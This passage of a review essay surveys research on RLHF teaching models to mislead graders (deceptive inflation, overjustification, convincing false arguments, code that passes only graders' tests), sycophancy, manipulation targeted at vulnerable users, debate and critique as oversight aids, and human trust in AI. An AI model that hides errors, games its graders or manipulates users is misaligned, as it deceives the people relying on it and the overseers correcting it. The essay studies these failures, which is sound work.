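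- *Trying openly* ends at 11 or −4, an average of 3.5. The log shows which, so the average rating is also 3.5.
- *Trying with errors hidden* ends at 11 or −5, an average of 3.0.
- After a hidden failure, the grader values the silent log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. The average rating for hiding errors is therefore 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 5.7.

The misleading policy is worse for the user but gets a much higher rating. With these values, hiding errors raises the rating unless the grader thinks there is at least an 83 percent chance that a silent log follows a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*: compared with the best policy, the system increases both its rating and the amount by which graders overestimate its performance.

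The second failure, *overjustification*, is showing off effort in a way that leaves the user worse off. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work he has done, leaving no time to plan the next step. In their software example, a quiet installation records only errors, while a verbose one prints a long log that the user would rather not see. Suppose that success is worth 5 points, failure −1 and the long log −1, and that the installation again works half the time. The quiet installation is better for the user, averaging 2.0 points against 1.5. But a grader who thinks a silent log has only a 10 percent chance of meaning success rates the quiet policy at −0.25 and the verbose one at 1.5, so training favours the verbose policy.

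A trusting grader does even worse in this example. If she believes there is a 90 percent chance that a silent log means success, she values it at 4.5 points. The assistant can produce a silent log by doing nothing, whereas trying quietly would earn only 1.75 points on average, because it sometimes produces a visible error.

Lang and colleagues prove that when what happened fully determines the log, and training favours a policy that is not truly the best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a grader who chooses between logs by a simple probabilistic rule. It describes which policies ideal training would favour, not how often real training produces such policies.

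Knowing the assistant's habits would protect the grader. A grader who knew that the assistant always hid its errors would read a silent log as a failure and give the policy its true rating of 3.0, though Lang and colleagues consider such complete knowledge unrealistic. General suspicion is a poor substitute. If the CUDA installation seldom works, the assistant should stop after the driver, but a very suspicious grader marks it down for a silence that hides no error, and training then favours an attempt that will probably fail.

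The researchers also simulated training that accounted for the grader's blind spots. It found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had not, although they attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the ratings did not contain enough information to tell good behaviour from bad.

### An experiment with timed graders

Wen and colleagues looked for the effect in real people. They used two tasks with known answers:

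- *Reading.* A model based on LLaMA-2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023, chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five graders, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
- *Programming.* A model based on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs to solve set problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it on tests of their own.

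Graders earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. In the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. The *specific* one was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the *general* one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbot answers. In programming, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because graders in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

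| Task | Change in approval | Graders' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which restates the result. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise. With the specific reward, graders ended up doing worse than chance on questions with two possible answers.

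Carelessness does not explain the results either. Graders used their full three minutes in the reading task, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71 to 90 percent of graders, depending on the setup.

Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which exposed its mistakes. Afterwards, its false arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed every test the graders thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often.

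### A failed replication

In a later reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on how natural this training was. They found that the code cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), to fewer than 500 during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, the shortened text lacked the information needed to answer 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward model was not given the story at all. Training could therefore always reward a plausible argument but seldom reward an answer for being correct.

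Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave the whole story to both Llama and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50 percent in the original experiment.

They attribute the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, entirely to the missing text, but their own further test does not support so strong a claim. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the pattern did not return. The change of model or of prompting may have removed it. They also recruited no human graders, so they could not measure how convincing the model's wrong answers were to people, which Wen and colleagues did measure. A model that is right 72 percent of the time could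 still be more convincing than before when it is wrong.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that shortened text is common in training outside the richest laboratories, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real graders lack the time to check long documents. The second point is reasonable and matches the theory of partial observation, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and mentioned neither feature. In programming, the code also cut off about a third of the prompts, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect there, so the programming result is more reliable.

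The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can teach a model to mislead when the model has no access to the truth and the reward isn't based on it. It is weak evidence about how often this happens in the training of current chatbots, because they can read far longer documents and developers often train them on tasks with checkable answers.

### Flattery and ratings from users

*Sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is better documented. Sharma and colleagues found that people rating answers for Anthropic were more likely to prefer those that matched a user's beliefs, and that training models to satisfy these preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement, as recounted in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). The theoretical paper *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a bias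 in the preference data carries over into the reward and then into the model's behaviour.

In the best-known case, OpenAI withdrew an update to its widely used GPT-4o model in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a user who said they felt like both a god and a prophet, to which the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." Such flattery usually strengthens a false belief the user already holds, so counting only new false beliefs would understate the harm.

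Chandna and colleagues accept that deployed systems have learned to mislead people. They attribute this to training on ratings from users rather than from paid graders. Paid graders are told to look for mistakes, whereas a user may press a thumbs-up button simply because the response pleased them.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. At that rate, an inspector who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Real people may be harder to manipulate than simulated ones, so the experiment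 can't be used to estimate how many of them would be deceived.

Training on feedback from real users has produced milder results. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers rewarded a model for replies likely to receive a "Love" reaction. Under the strongest version of the training, the share of replies containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.8 percent, because users had often given that reaction to messages such as "bye, sending love!" The model had learned a feature that pleased users without improving the answer. A warm goodbye does not create a false belief, but training would reinforce a pleasing falsehood in the same way. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviours over different periods instead of a single reaction, so that developers can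 see which one the model is exploiting.

### Debate as an aid to judgement

If graders approve falsehoods because they cannot check them, a second model might do some of the checking. In *debate*, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a judge picks between the answers. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge does not have to find them alone.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters, versions of GPT-4-Turbo, could read the story and the judges could not. A program marked each quotation as verified if it really appeared in the text. The comparison was *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an assigned answer, right half of the time, and the judge may question it. Accuracy with two possible answers was as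 follows:

| Help for the judge | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

In earlier work, people who could read the whole story got about 89 percent of such questions right, so debate almost made up for being unable to read it. Judges could also tell fairly well when their answers were right. In debates where they could not question the debaters, judges were at least 75 percent confident in 65 percent of their answers, and 94 percent of those answers were right. Letting judges question the debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

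Khan and colleagues then used model judges to select each model's most persuasive arguments. In debate, more persuasive models led judges to the truth more often, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. In consultancy, where one system presents one answer, greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate. This is separate evidence for Wen and colleagues' concern, since consultancy resembles ordinary RLHF and selecting for approval made the system's wrong answers relatively more convincing. The advantage that truth had in debate may not extend to ordinary conversation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found in experiments that truth and falsehood were equally persuasive when people were unsure.

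The hidden story makes these gains hard to generalise. Debaters gave the judge verified quotations from the story, so some of the improvement came from new information rather than better judgement. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such quotations, a debater could invent a different story and a judge who had not read the real one could not tell. Many questions in science or politics have no single text to quote from.

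Results are weaker when there is no hidden text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which debate did not consistently beat letting judges answer directly, and helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the paper's own five experiments, 507 people judged questions on little-known scientific and technological subjects, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. The researchers chose the questions so that about half of the judges would start with a mistaken general belief. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to accept a false claim about American policy towards them.

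Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3 percent before and 48.8 after). The rise was statistically significant, but the judges were choosing between two statements, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The percentages fit 53 right answers out of 92 after debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy. The debate score is not reliably better than guessing, and chance alone would produce a gap that large between the two groups about one time in four. Debate seems to have moved people away from a mistaken belief without making them good judges. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was not statistically significant.

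Using several judges looked more promising, since weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Results were mixed when AI models were the judges. When not prompted to adopt a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. Developers who replace human graders with cheaper models therefore cannot assume that debate will improve the grading.

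### Critique and other kinds of help

Another approach is to have people judge a criticism of an answer, on the theory that finding a mistake is easier than solving the problem. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, answered 46.1 percent of university-entrance mathematics questions correctly. People who criticised its answers were right 53.1 percent of the time, and people who judged criticisms of those answers were right 56.3 percent of the time. The percentages suggest that there were 128 answers at each stage, in which case judging criticisms produced only four more correct answers than criticising the model's answers directly.

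Help can also make graders depend on the helper. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gave assistance to people checking factual claims that a model was unsure about. Unaided, they were right 69.3 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the model alone. When they saw the model's verdict with its reasoning or confidence, they tended to rely on it too much. Debate did not help them when the model was right or hurt them when it was wrong, and the researchers suspect that people may have ignored the debate.

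*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar problem on questions where the model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers helped people when its first choice was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a procedure in which models work through their disagreement instead of trying to win. It improved judges' accuracy by 12.9 percent on average.

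In most of these studies, a judge gets help evaluating answers from a finished model. Using debate during training is a harder test, because the model then adapts to the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite two attempts from 2026. Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate reduced the exploitation of flawed rewards compared with a standard method that uses feedback from an AI system. Wells and colleagues used a weaker model as the judge and improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised system also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests by Engels and colleagues in which debate did better than the other supervision methods they tested, but every method worked less often as the supervised system became stronger.

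## What people believe about the limits of AI systems

The graders and judges in those experiments knew that some of the answers were wrong. Ordinary users are not warned, so how carefully they read depends on what they already believe about AI errors. Most people seem to know that chatbots make mistakes, though this doesn't mean they can tell which answers are wrong. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center. About half did not use chatbots, and most of those gave possible inaccuracy as one of their reasons. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 82 percent of participants were familiar with hallucinations.

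### False answers that users remember

Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States about false or misleading answers and interviewed 12 of them in early 2024. In the survey, 54 percent said they had received oversimplified answers and 42 percent outdated ones. About half said they had received misleading answers when asking about research, and 30 percent when asking about education.

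Most of these answers look like errors rather than deception in the functional sense, and an oversimplified answer may contain no false sentences. Nine of the 12 interviewees also thought that ChatGPT did not deceive anyone intentionally, and one of them said, "I take it as incompetence."

The survey cannot show how common misleading answers are, because Zhan and colleagues recruited only people who said they had already received some. It also over-represents the kinds that users can recognise. A reader may notice that an answer is out of date from the years it mentions, but an invented name can look real. Interviewees found partly correct answers especially hard to judge. For example, a marketing manager asked for leading thinkers in her industry and received a mixture of real and invented people.

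After receiving misleading answers, 54 percent of survey respondents kept using ChatGPT, 39 percent used it less and 7 percent stopped. Only 9 percent said they always checked its answers. Trust fell for four interviewees and rose for a few others as they found tasks that ChatGPT did well. Some interviewees had never expected it to be fully reliable. A rise in trust may be reasonable, since a user who learns where a system works well knows its limits better.

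Most interviewees said they checked answers when the task was important. This is sensible, but it works only if they are able to check. A solicitor who said he checked almost every response also admitted that on unfamiliar subjects he would take the response "as the truth".

Surveys like this count only the false answers that people noticed. The error rate a user sees is the system's actual error rate multiplied by the share of mistakes the user notices. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 percent of tax questions wrong. An accountant who notices 80 percent of the mistakes sees an error rate of 8 percent, while a client who notices 20 percent sees 2 percent. The client gets wrong answers just as often but has reason to think the chatbot makes a quarter as many mistakes as the accountant sees. A survey would therefore record more errors among people who are better protected against them because they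 notice more of them.

Self-report is even less useful for measuring deception, because people who are still deceived don't know it. They can report only attempts that failed or that they discovered later.

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 68 percent of participants said they had experienced hallucinations, 18 percent said they had not, and 14 percent were unsure. One unsure participant had noticed none but said, "I can't rule out being affected". That caution is justified, because *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found hallucinations in 163 of 400 real dialogues with language models, or 41 percent. At that rate, someone who had ten unrelated conversations would have about a 0.5 percent chance (0.592¹⁰) of encountering none.

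Newer models may do better, and some uses, such as shortening one's own text, are safer than others. But even if only 5 percent of conversations contained a hallucination, someone who had 50 conversations would have about an 8 percent chance of avoiding them all. Many people who say they have never seen a hallucination have probably missed one.

Complaints are also a poor guide to whether people recognise AI hallucinations. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites an analysis of three million mobile app reviews, in which only 1.75 percent of the reports of AI errors concerned hallucinations. Users may seldom encounter hallucinations in these apps, or they may seldom recognise them.

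### Trust and checking

People who use chatbots trust the news they get from them much more than non-users do. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports on an international survey in which 44 percent of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of non-users and 20 percent of people overall. People who already trust chatbots are more likely to start using them, so the gap does not show that using a chatbot makes people trust it. Users' good experiences also do not show that their trust is deserved, because an unnoticed wrong answer feels the same as a right one.

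In the 27 countries and territories where the researchers asked about checking, 9 percent of people used chatbots for news and 4 percent said they always or often clicked through to the original source. By these rounded figures, somewhat less than half of chatbot news users click through regularly. Of those who click through, 51 percent do so to get more detail, so not every click is an attempt to verify the news. However, chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked for that purpose. The Reuters Institute warns that these self-reports may be too high or too low, because people can misremember their habits or give the answer that sounds responsible.

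Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and six in ten American adults in Gottfried and colleagues' survey said they read these summaries. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covered six countries, found that half of the people who saw AI search answers trusted them. A third said they consistently clicked through to the sources, and 28 percent said they rarely or never did.

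People also often seem to use AI output at work without checking it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems, but 66 percent had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56 percent had made mistakes in their work because of AI. People may therefore accept individual AI answers without checking them even if they distrust AI in general.

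The 66 percent figure is the share of people who have relied on unchecked AI output at work, not the share of output that goes unchecked. It does not distinguish someone who skipped one check from someone who never checks. The figure for mistakes is also incomplete, because people can report only the mistakes they discover. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust in AI global insights 2025 Australia snapshot* (2025), a smaller share of people in Australia than globally had relied on unchecked output at work (57 percent), but a slightly larger share reported mistakes (59 percent). This fits the idea that checking reveals mistakes, but a small difference in one country is weak evidence for it.

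### The calibration gap

Many users think they would notice a wrong answer. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell whether ChatGPT was right, especially on familiar subjects. One said she could sometimes tell from an answer's strange wording.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this ability with 301 Americans. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these give a measure of its own confidence, which users do not normally see. Participants read a question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared both kinds of confidence with the truth, using two measures:

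- *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the distance between confidence and accuracy: ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|, where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Zero is perfect.
- *Area under the curve* (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means no ability to tell them apart, and 1 is perfect.

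ECE measures how well a user knows how often a system is wrong, while AUC measures how well she can tell which answers are wrong. Suppose a model gets 55 of 100 questions right and a user gives every answer a 55 percent chance of being right. Her ECE is zero, but her AUC is 0.5 because she rates right and wrong answers the same.

The *calibration gap* is the distance between the model's confidence and the confidence that people place in its answers. Steyvers and colleagues measured it by comparing the ECE of each. People's ECE was much higher for all three models, and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they thought the models were right more often than they were. The researchers also found a *discrimination gap* in AUC:

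| Model and type of question | Model's confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version), short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The overconfidence may partly reflect the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected them to cover a wide range of model confidence, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered only 55 and 50 percent correctly. Participants who expected the models to do as well as they do on ordinary questions would have overrated them. The discrimination gap is stronger evidence because AUC does not depend on how high a person's confidence is overall. All three models are now old, and people's expectations may have changed since the experiments.

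A second set of experiments varied the wording and length of the explanations. People's confidence rose with the model's stated confidence, from "I am not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of the answer and the model's confidence. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, since their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

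This seems to conflict with Danry and colleagues' finding that readers responded to the quality of an explanation's reasoning. The subject matter may explain the difference. Readers can often follow an argument about a news headline, but most of Steyvers and colleagues' participants didn't know enough to assess an exam answer in a specialised subject, so they had only cues such as length to judge by.

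Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording fitted, such as "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was low. Both gaps narrowed, but participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because people who doubted the model's answer seldom knew a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. Outside an experiment, a doubtful user could look the answer up, so matching the wording to the model's confidence might help more.

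Because people respond to wording, a system can also mislead them by writing "I am sure" about a false answer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models might do this without being told to deceive. Training on human ratings may favour the long, detailed explanations that people prefer, or a model that has already given an answer may continue with text that supports it. Only the first reason could make the unjustified confidence a form of deception rather than an error, and the experiments did not test either one.

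Participants who thought they knew a subject well were no better than other participants at judging the model's answers about it. With GPT-3.5, people who expected to get more than half of a topic's questions right had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants rated their own knowledge and mostly lacked specialised knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about experts.

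### Confidence in spotting AI-made material

People can also misjudge their ability to recognise AI-made material. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, distinguish three kinds of overconfidence:

- *Overestimation* is expecting a higher score than one gets.
- *Overplacement* is ranking oneself too high compared with other people.
- *Overprecision* is being too certain about individual judgements.

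In November 2025, 973 American adults watched 18 silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and judged which were AI-generated. Before starting, they predicted on average that they would get 61.9 percent right, and they got 62.5 percent. Their average certainty about each video was 63.7 percent. As a group, they therefore showed no significant overestimation of their scores or excess certainty in their answers, but they ranked themselves 12.8 percentile points too high.

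Some of that overplacement may be an artefact of the comparison group. Participants compared themselves with American adults in general, while Xue and colleagues ranked them against the other participants. If people who take online studies are better than average at spotting AI videos, some participants were right to rank themselves highly.

The averages also hide large differences between people:

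| | Lowest-scoring quarter | Highest-scoring quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of videos judged correctly | 45% | 82% |
| Share they expected to judge correctly | 59% | 64% |
| Average certainty about each video | 62% | 67% |
| Actual rank (percentile) | 13th | 90th |
| Rank they gave themselves (percentile) | 59th | 67th |

Xue and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that the least skilled people overrate themselves the most. But with only 18 videos, luck strongly affects who lands in the bottom quarter. If everyone had the same 62.5 percent chance of judging each video correctly, scores would still have a standard deviation of √(0.625 × 0.375/18), or 11.4 percentage points. The actual figure was 13.7 points, so luck could account for about 70 percent of the variance in scores (11.4²/13.7²). If so, the bottom quarter would average about 57 percent on a new set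 of videos, close to the 59 percent they predicted.

Much of the apparent overestimation among the worst performers may therefore reflect bad luck. But many individuals must still have misjudged themselves, because their predictions varied far more (a standard deviation of 19 points) than their scores would have without luck (about 8 points).

Overconfidence is clearer when the task is harder. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), participants did little better than guessing when they tried to tell real product reviews from AI-written ones, as in many of the studies reviewed in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026). Their confidence was well above their accuracy, and the more confident participants were not reliably more accurate. This fits earlier research by Moore and Healy, cited by Xue and colleagues, in which people overestimated their scores on difficult quizzes and underestimated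 them on easy ones. If the same holds for AI-made material, people will overestimate their accuracy more as generators improve, unless they lower their expectations.

Overconfidence may also help false beliefs spread. In Xue and colleagues' study, people who were overconfident in their judgements were more willing to share videos they thought were real and less willing to share those they thought were AI-made. The study cannot show that overconfidence caused these differences, because participants judged each video and said whether they would share it at the same time.

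People who rated their AI literacy higher were better at recognising AI videos, but their opinion of their own ability was higher by an even larger margin, so they were more overconfident on all three measures. This evidence against AI literacy is weakened by the fact that the three questions used to measure it were about detecting AI-made material. Someone who thinks they are good at detection would tend to report high literacy and predict a high score, whatever they knew about AI.

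Frequent use of AI tools, a more independent measure, was also associated with better performance and greater overconfidence, though the link with overconfidence was weaker. Older participants were more overconfident because they scored lower but did not rate themselves correspondingly lower.

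## Whether feedback, warnings and experience protect people

People who trust a chatbot's answers more than they should might correct the mistake simply by using it, if they found out how its advice turned out. Someone who asks for a recipe knows by dinner whether it worked, but someone who asks about a pension may not know for thirty years. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who ran the three-party Turing test, worked with three colleagues on four preregistered experiments about this kind of learning, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

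### Learning from an assistant's record

Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic, probability and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Many of the questions were counterintuitive. One asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (it moves forwards too). The students in the first two experiments got 49 percent right, about what guessing would achieve. The rest of the session went as follows:

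1. The researchers chose five of the questions for each participant, based on her answers and her confidence in them.
2. She discussed each one for up to five minutes with "an advisor". This was usually a language model, which the researchers had told to argue for one of the two answers and had allowed to lie.
3. She answered the question again. In some experiments she then saw the correct answer, which is ground-truth feedback.
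4. The first four conversations gave the assistant a record. A *helpful* assistant argued for the right answer every time, a *mixed* one half the time and an *unhelpful* one never.
5. In the fifth conversation the assistant always argued against her original answer, and the researchers recorded whether she switched.

In the first four conversations, every assistant agreed with the participant twice and disagreed with her twice, so the helpful assistants did not simply tell people they were right.

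Some people would change their answer on second thoughts even without advice. Jones and colleagues put the chance of this at (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance is 50 percent for someone with no confidence, 40 percent at a confidence of 0.2, and zero for someone with complete confidence. This baseline is an assumption, because no group reconsidered its answers without advice. It is probably too high, since a person with a slight preference may well choose the same answer every time. Comparisons between a helpful and an unhelpful assistant do not depend on it.

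The table shows how many people adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation:

| Experiment and model | Feedback | Participant's view of the last question | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, GPT-4.5 | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, GPT-4.5 | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 | Yes | Confident and right | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 | No | Confident and right | 38% | – | 48% |
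| 4, GPT-5 | Yes | Confident, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | – |

Without feedback, people who were unsure of the last answer followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row as often as one that had always been right. Those who were confident were slightly more likely to follow the assistant that had been wrong, though that gap could be due to chance.

Feedback protected people fully only when they also had a firm belief of their own. In the first experiment, participants had just seen the assistant fail four times, and 61 percent still adopted its fifth answer, compared with a baseline of about 40 percent. In the third experiment, where participants had been 95 percent confident on average, 21 percent switched, which was not reliably above the baseline of about 3 percent.

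The third experiment also shows that feedback can make people easier to deceive. The assistant always argued for a falsehood in the last conversation. The falsehood convinced 67 percent of people when feedback had confirmed that the assistant was helpful earlier, compared with 38 percent without feedback. With about 50 people in each group, chance would rarely produce so large a gap. Feedback on past answers protects people from a system that is regularly wrong, but it makes them more vulnerable to one that is honest until a falsehood is useful.

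Feedback can also cause underreliance, where people reject correct answers. In the first experiment, the assistant's last answer was right for about half of the participants. Across the three groups, people adopted it 76 percent of the time when it was right and 82 percent when it was wrong. They had learned about the assistant as a whole, which did not help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Their accuracy on the last question fell from 51 percent before the conversation to 47 percent after it.

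### Trust that starts high

People relied heavily on the assistant from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to begin cautiously and rely on it more as it proved itself. In the fourth experiment, which recruited adults online, GPT-5 persuaded 83 percent of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, whereas human advisers persuaded 50 percent. After giving four right answers, GPT-5 persuaded 90 percent, which was not a significant rise. The researchers conclude that experience does less to build people's trust in these systems than to reduce it when they see the systems fail.

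The evidence that people lose trust is stronger than the evidence that they do not gain it. The figure of 83 percent had little room to rise. The comparison was also uneven, because about 80 percent of the first conversations it used involved a true answer, but only half of the last ones did. When the researchers used first conversations in which the assistant's answer was right or wrong at random, a good record raised GPT-5's success from 74 to 90 percent, a difference that was only just statistically significant. A confirmed good record also made people easier to persuade in the third experiment. A good record probably adds some trust, but people have most of their trust in the assistant before the first message.

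Participants without feedback still noticed some difference between the assistants. In the second experiment, they rated how often the assistant had said incorrect things on a scale from 1 to 7, and gave the helpful one 3.0 and the unhelpful one 4.0. In the third, people agreed with 81 percent of the assistants' true answers and 48 percent of their false ones in the first four conversations. But those who resisted the false answers were no more sceptical in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. In the earlier paid quiz, by contrast, people followed Claude less after resisting one of its false arguments. This may be because they could earn money or because they answered twice as many questions.

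People learned from feedback even without a conversation. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. With feedback, 25 percent adopted a hint from a helpful assistant and 6 percent adopted one from an unhelpful assistant. This gap of 19 percentage points is much smaller than the 46-point gap in conversations, but the two are more similar in odds. A helpful assistant's odds of success were 5.2 times an unhelpful one's with hints and 7.6 times with conversations. People seem to have judged the assistant by its record, without needing any rapport with it. Conversation mainly made the assistant more persuasive overall, with a success rate of 42 percent compared with 17 percent for hints alone.

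A good record made much less difference for human advisers. People followed helpful advisers 51 percent of the time and mixed ones 45 percent. The advisers were other participants, who often knew little about the answer they had to defend, and their muddled explanations may have offset the trust they gained by being right.

The comparison with human advisers is also evidence on whether people would be safer if they knew they were talking to a machine. Participants were not told who their adviser was, but 94 percent of those who talked to GPT-5, whose messages were about four times as long as a person's, correctly judged it to be an AI system. Participants were suspicious in general, and 53 percent of those with a human adviser also thought it was an AI system. The two rates still give a d′ of about 1.5, far above that of the judges who talked to GPT-4 in a Turing test. Recognising the machine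 did not make people wary of its advice, as they followed it more often than they followed a human's. A label saying "this is an AI" prevents a false belief about who is speaking, but these results give no reason to expect it to prevent other false beliefs.

### When the truth has an advantage

People could protect themselves without feedback if false arguments were less convincing than true ones. To test for this truth advantage, Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last conversations in which the truth of the assistant's answer was unrelated to its record. When people disagreed with the models, the models persuaded them 81 percent of the time with the truth and 71 percent with a falsehood.

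The advantage depended almost entirely on how confident people had been. As confidence rose from 50 to 90 percent, the model's estimated success at misleading people who had the right answer fell from 82 to 60 percent, while its estimated success at correcting people who had the wrong answer fell only from 83 to 77 percent. The estimated gap between truth and falsehood therefore grew from about 1 percentage point to about 17.

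However, few answers had this protection. Participants were at least 90 percent confident in only 21 percent of their initial answers, and 45 percent of those confident answers were wrong. People also tend to consult chatbots about things they are unsure of, and when participants were unsure, truth and falsehood were equally persuasive.

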